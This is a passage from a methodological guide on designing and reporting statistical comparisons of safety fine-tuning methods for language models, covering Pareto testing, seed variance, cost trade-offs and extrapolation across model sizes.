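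This theory can't rank two training methods. Its frontier covers every possible rule that uses the same inputs, regardless of how the rule is found, so two methods with the same inputs have the same frontier. The uncertainty comes only from the sample of people, not from training seeds. The theory could show that a finished model falls short of what is possible, but not whether retraining with another method would usually get closer.

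### Certifying settings of a trained model

Pareto Testing checks which settings of a trained model meet a user's requirements. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* for language models that can skip some computation to save time. The user sets a limit for each risk, such as the error rate, and an acceptable probability of wrongly certifying that a setting meets those limits, such as 5%.

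The procedure splits the test data in two. It uses the first part to find the undominated settings and sort them by how likely they are to meet the limits. It then tests the settings in that order on the second part, each against the null hypothesis that at least one risk exceeds its limit. It stops at the first setting for which it can't reject this hypothesis, and certifies all the settings before it. With a probability of at least 95%, every certified setting meets every limit.

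Because the order of the tests is fixed before the second part of the data comes in, each test can use the full 5% significance level. Suppose a user requires that at most 5% of answers be unsafe. If a setting produces no unsafe answers, an exact binomial test needs 59 prompts to certify it at the 5% significance level. With a Bonferroni correction for 50 settings, it would need 135.

The guarantee assumes that the test prompts are drawn independently from the same source as later prompts, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for weak spots. It also applies only to the model tested. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) considers such methods only for settings that can change after training, because training large models repeatedly is not feasible. These settings include the filter cutoffs and intervention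 strengths described earlier, but not a penalty weight in the training objective.

If the procedure certifies a model from method A but not one from method B, the difference may come from the models' random seeds, so it doesn't show that A is the better method. To compare the methods, the researcher can combine certification with the attainment function by checking whether the procedure certifies any setting at a given goal in each run, then comparing how many runs of each method succeed. This protects against lucky test scores within a run, but the sample size for comparing the methods is still the number of runs.

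## A protocol for a safety trade-off claim

Sun, Zhang and colleagues make a typical trade-off claim in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026). Their method, a form of gradient projection, removes the part of each safety training step that would raise the model's loss on a small set of general-capability data. Compared with standard training, it raised the average performance gain over ten tests from 34.0% to 42.7% on one base model and from 19.7% to 33.0% on another. The protocol below tests whether projection gives a better trade-off than replay, a rival method that mixes general data into the safety data.

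### Before the sweep

The team first writes down a claim that the experiment could prove wrong: "When a developer fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this safety dataset, a projection run meets more of the useful goals, on average, than a replay run." This claim specifies the base model and the data, and the team defines "useful" in its next decisions.

Safety is the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely, and capability is its accuracy on an instruction-following test. The team also measures over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, and caps it at 10%. In *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022), Karl, Pielok and colleagues advise deciding for each requirement whether more is always better or a certain level is enough. Li and colleagues give an example from software configuration, where a product has to be valid before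 its cost matters. Yet many studies combine validity and cost into one hypervolume, which can favor cheap products that don't work. A safe model that refuses ordinary questions is like one of those products, so a cap suits over-refusal better than a third axis.

Suppose the starting model has 70% capability, and nobody would deploy a version with less than 80% safety or 60% capability. The reference point is then (0.80, 0.60). The main comparison is average hypervolume, divided by the area above both limits to give the share of useful goals attained.

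Both methods start from the same model, use the same safety data and pool of general data, and get nine trials each to tune settings such as the batch size. The tuned values may differ between the methods, because identical settings can favor one of them. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a slight increase in the learning rate reversed which of two pretraining datasets was better.

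Replay's knob is the share of general data. Projection has no obvious knob, so the team varies its learning rate. The team tests six values for each knob, from one that barely changes the model to one that pushes capability below the limit. The 18 tuning trials help the team find these ranges, but the results exclude their scores.

### Running the sweep and scoring the models

Comparing two methods at six settings with five seeds requires training 60 models, grouped into five runs per method. The team trains them in random order so that a software update or a faulty machine doesn't affect mainly one method. It also decides in advance when to retrain a model. A power failure justifies retraining, but a collapsed model is a result and stays in the analysis. If none of a run's models meets the limits and the cap, the run scores zero.

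Different seeds also have to produce different training runs. Li (2026) found in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* that the component that shuffles the training data had ignored the seed, so DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 51.18% with three different seeds. After the fix, the scores varied with the seed. Comparing the weights of two models trained with different seeds would have exposed the error within minutes.

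The team scores all 60 models on 500 harmful requests, 500 harmless requests and 500 capability questions. It drops any model that refuses more than 38 of the harmless requests. This limit is stricter than the 10% cap so that a model with a true refusal rate of 10% would pass less than 5% of the time. The team keeps the undominated models among those remaining in each run and scores them on a second set of prompts of the same size, where the 10% cap applies as stated. If each run keeps four models, the two rounds take 150,000 answers.

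The plot shows, for each method, the goals that at least one, three and all five runs attain, next to a plot of the differences. Suppose the runs attain these shares of the useful goals:

Projection: 15%, 13%, 16%, 12%, 14%

Replay: 11%, 13.5%, 10%, 9%, 11.5%

Projection averages 14% and replay 11%, a difference of 3 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.4). Projection beats replay in 23 of the 25 pairs of runs, so the rank test gives p = 0.032. Krishnamachari recommends reporting results in this order, with the effect size first and the p-value last.

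The sensitivity check repeats the comparison with other reference points, caps of 5% and 15%, a second judge and a logarithmic safety scale. Not every version needs a significant result, but the team reports any that reverse the order of the methods. If replay is ahead whenever the capability limit is above 66%, a developer who can spare only 4 points of capability should choose replay.

### Costs and savings

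Li trained about 240 models in about 235 GPU hours for roughly $705. At that rate, 60 models would take about 59 GPU hours and cost about $180. Many of Li's models had only 1.5 billion parameters and the training runs were short, so training a 7-billion-parameter model on a larger safety dataset would probably cost several times as much, which many research groups could still afford.

| Design | Trained models | Runs per method | What it gives up |
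|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 60 | 5 | Power to detect modest gaps |
| Knob turned after training | 10 | 5 | A verdict on the method without that knob |
| Three settings near the safety floor | 30 | 5 | The rest of the trade-off |
| Two planned stages | 60, or 120 if needed | 5 or 10 | Some power at each stage |
| Six base models | 72 | 6 | A verdict on any single base model |
| Smaller model | 60, each at lower cost | 5 | Direct evidence at the intended size |

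Even the full design reliably detects only gaps of about two standard deviations or more. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.8 standard deviations, but the true figure is about 20%.

The team can save the most training compute by varying a setting that can be changed after training, such as weight interpolation or an intervention strength. With interpolation, it trains each method once per seed, blends each trained model with the original at six strengths, and gets ten fronts from ten trained models, though it still has to score 60 models. The result applies to each method combined with interpolation, which is what a developer who interpolates needs to know. If the team instead trained all 60 models, it would have 30 runs per method, and the detectable gap would fall to about three quarters of a standard deviation.

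If the decision depends on one safety floor, such as 90%, the team can train only the three settings that came closest to it in the tuning trials. This halves the amount of training but provides little information for users with other floors.

Adding seeds in stages saves money when the difference is large. The number of stages has to be fixed in advance, because a researcher who tests after five runs, adds five more if the result is not significant, and tests again at the 0.05 level has about an 8% chance of a false alarm. Testing at 0.025 each time keeps the total below 5%. To be significant at the first stage under this stricter threshold, projection could lose at most one of the 25 pairs. The result in the example would not meet that requirement, so the team would train the other 60 models.

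With six base models and one run per method on each, the team can treat the runs on each base model as a pair. If projection does better on all six, p = 0.031, and the claim covers more than one model. The team has to set the limits relative to each starting model, since 60% capability may be a small loss for one and a large one for another. If projection does worse on one of the six, the team can't tell from this design whether the base model or the seed was the cause.

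### When training cannot be repeated

No developer will train a frontier model 60 times to compare two safety methods. A short fine-tuning stage may take little enough compute to repeat even on a large model, but pretraining takes too much, and reinforcement learning can also take a lot. The experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) took over 400,000 GPU-hours.

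A developer choosing which of two finished models to release doesn't need repeated training runs, because any effect of the random seed is part of the model that users will get. One run per method and enough new prompts can settle that choice. But the result doesn't show which method to use for the next model.

A developer who can't repeat the training runs needs a substitute for them. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that every such substitute saves compute by adding an assumption. One option is to compare public models that other developers trained with the two methods. This assumes that the models don't differ in other ways that matter, but newer models usually combine newer methods with newer data. Another option is to use a kind of training that takes less compute. Privacy and unlearning studies, for example, often fine-tune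 a model on a text several times to imitate pretraining, where the model may see the text only once. The repetition makes the model memorize more, so these studies tend to overestimate how much a pretrained model would leak.

The most useful substitute for comparing training methods on the large model is usually to repeat the whole experiment on smaller models. This gives sound evidence about the small models, including how much scores vary between seeds. To apply the result to the large model, the developer has to assume that the method that is better at small scale is also better at large scale. König and colleagues point out that confirming this assumption requires at least some training at a larger scale.

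How often rankings carry over depends on what researchers compare. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on 25 datasets for *DataDecide*. The better of two datasets at 150 million parameters was also better at 1 billion in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Extrapolating from several small sizes did no better than ranking at one size. Wang and colleagues got much closer agreement between 125 million and 1 billion parameters by training the small models with a very low learning rate. It is unclear whether this would work for safety training, where such a low rate might leave the model's behavior almost unchanged.

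Rankings of fine-tuning methods look less stable. Li compared several on grade-school math, using models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At 1.5 billion, SimPO, a variant of DPO, scored 38.7% and supervised fine-tuning 54.4%. At 7 billion, SimPO was the best of five methods with 85.8%, and supervised fine-tuning was the worst with 76.4%. Much of this reversal comes from answer format. When Li accepted correct answers in any format, SimPO lost 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters and supervised fine-tuning gained 3.9, leaving SimPO only 0.6 points ahead. Li also used the same learning rate at every size and had, in effect, one training run per method at 7 billion. The experiment therefore shows that a ranking can reverse as models grow, but not that it would still reverse if each method were well tuned.

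*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) reports a similar change between much smaller models. Its method, RDPO, came third at 135 million parameters and was clearly the best at 1.7 billion. The best settings for small models could be very different from those for 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the researchers retuned the rival methods.

Results are more predictable within one method. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that stable training recipes follow curves that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted such a curve to models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and extended it to 72 billion. But recipes plateau at different levels, so one that leads early may finish behind. A developer should therefore extrapolate each method separately instead of assuming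 that the gap between them stays constant.

None of these comparisons ranked safety methods by their trade-off curves, and the effect of model size on safety varies across behaviors and studies. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), Canale trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with the same recipe and an analysis plan fixed in advance. The compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size, while the compute needed to correct risky stated attitudes roughly tripled with a tenfold increase in size. How fast it grows for sycophancy was unclear from the data. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found larger models more vulnerable to attack in most families of open models, while *aiXamine* (2026) reports that safety levels off at around 4 billion parameters. Models well below that size may be poor substitutes for larger ones because they may be unable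 to learn the more complex safety behavior.

The trade-off may even disappear in larger models. Canale cites earlier work in which training on human preferences reduced the capability of models below about 10 billion parameters but improved it at 13 and 52 billion. A method that wins on small models by protecting capability could therefore lose its advantage on larger ones.

A developer can make the assumption more credible by repeating the experiment at two or three model sizes, retuning each time, and checking whether the gap between the methods shrinks. The developer can then predict the gap at full size and train one model per method at that size to test the prediction. The prediction should be a range, because a prediction of the gap's sign alone would be right half the time by chance. The range has to allow for more seed variance than the small models showed. In Li's experiment, the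 standard deviation for DPO was 0.61 points at 1.5 billion parameters, but two training runs at 3 billion scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

### Wording that fits the evidence

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| One run per method | "In this run, these models from projection dominate those from replay." |
| Three runs per method | "All three projection runs had a larger hypervolume than all three replay runs." |
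| Five or more runs per method, one base model | "On this base model, projection attains more of the useful goals on average", with the interval and p-value |
| Six or more base models | "Projection tends to give a better trade-off on base models of this kind." |
| Repeats on small models, one training per method at full size | "Projection was better in repeated runs at two smaller sizes, and the single comparison at full size agrees." |

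The wording in each row applies only if the data support it. With three runs per method, the two-sided rank test can't reach significance, so researchers should list all six values and claim nothing further. With two to five base models, they can report the result for each one but should not generalize to others. Sun and colleagues write that projection improves the "observed" trade-off, a word that suits a comparison of particular trained models.

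If the interval in the example had run from −2 to 8 points, it would have supported the claim that five runs did not settle which method is better, but not the claim that the methods perform equally well.

### What to report

1. The claim and the main comparison, as written before the sweep, with any later changes.
2. The objectives, prompts, judges, over-refusal cap and reference point, with the reason for each limit.
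3. For each method, the starting model, data, knob values, tuning trials and total compute.
4. The number of runs, what differed between them, and a check that the seeds had an effect.
5. Every failed, repeated or excluded training, and the rule that applied.
6. The scores of every evaluated model, including dominated ones, with its method, setting and seed.
7. Which prompts served for choosing models and which for the final scores.
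8. Attainment surfaces labeled with the number of runs.
9. The difference between the methods with its interval, then the test.
10. The conditions under which the new method loses, and any assumption about larger models.

Much of this is already standard advice. Krishnamachari's ten-point minimum for experimental papers includes a falsifiable hypothesis, strong baselines, several seeds, intervals for the effect and an account of where the method doesn't help. Krishnamachari recommends at least ten seeds, and 30 if the effect is small, so the five-run design falls short. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has for years asked authors about error bars and compute in its checklist. For trade-offs, Krishnamachari recommends plotting the fronts but gives no test for comparing them. Authors are therefore most likely to leave out the reference point, the cap, the attainment surfaces and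 the scores of dominated models.

Releasing every evaluated model's scores takes one small file, which Karl and colleagues call the archive. In the example, the file would have 60 rows, plus the second scores of the chosen models. A reader who accepts 15% over-refusal could then find a model that the original cap excluded. The file also shows how many attempts produced each front, which a plot of the front alone does not show.
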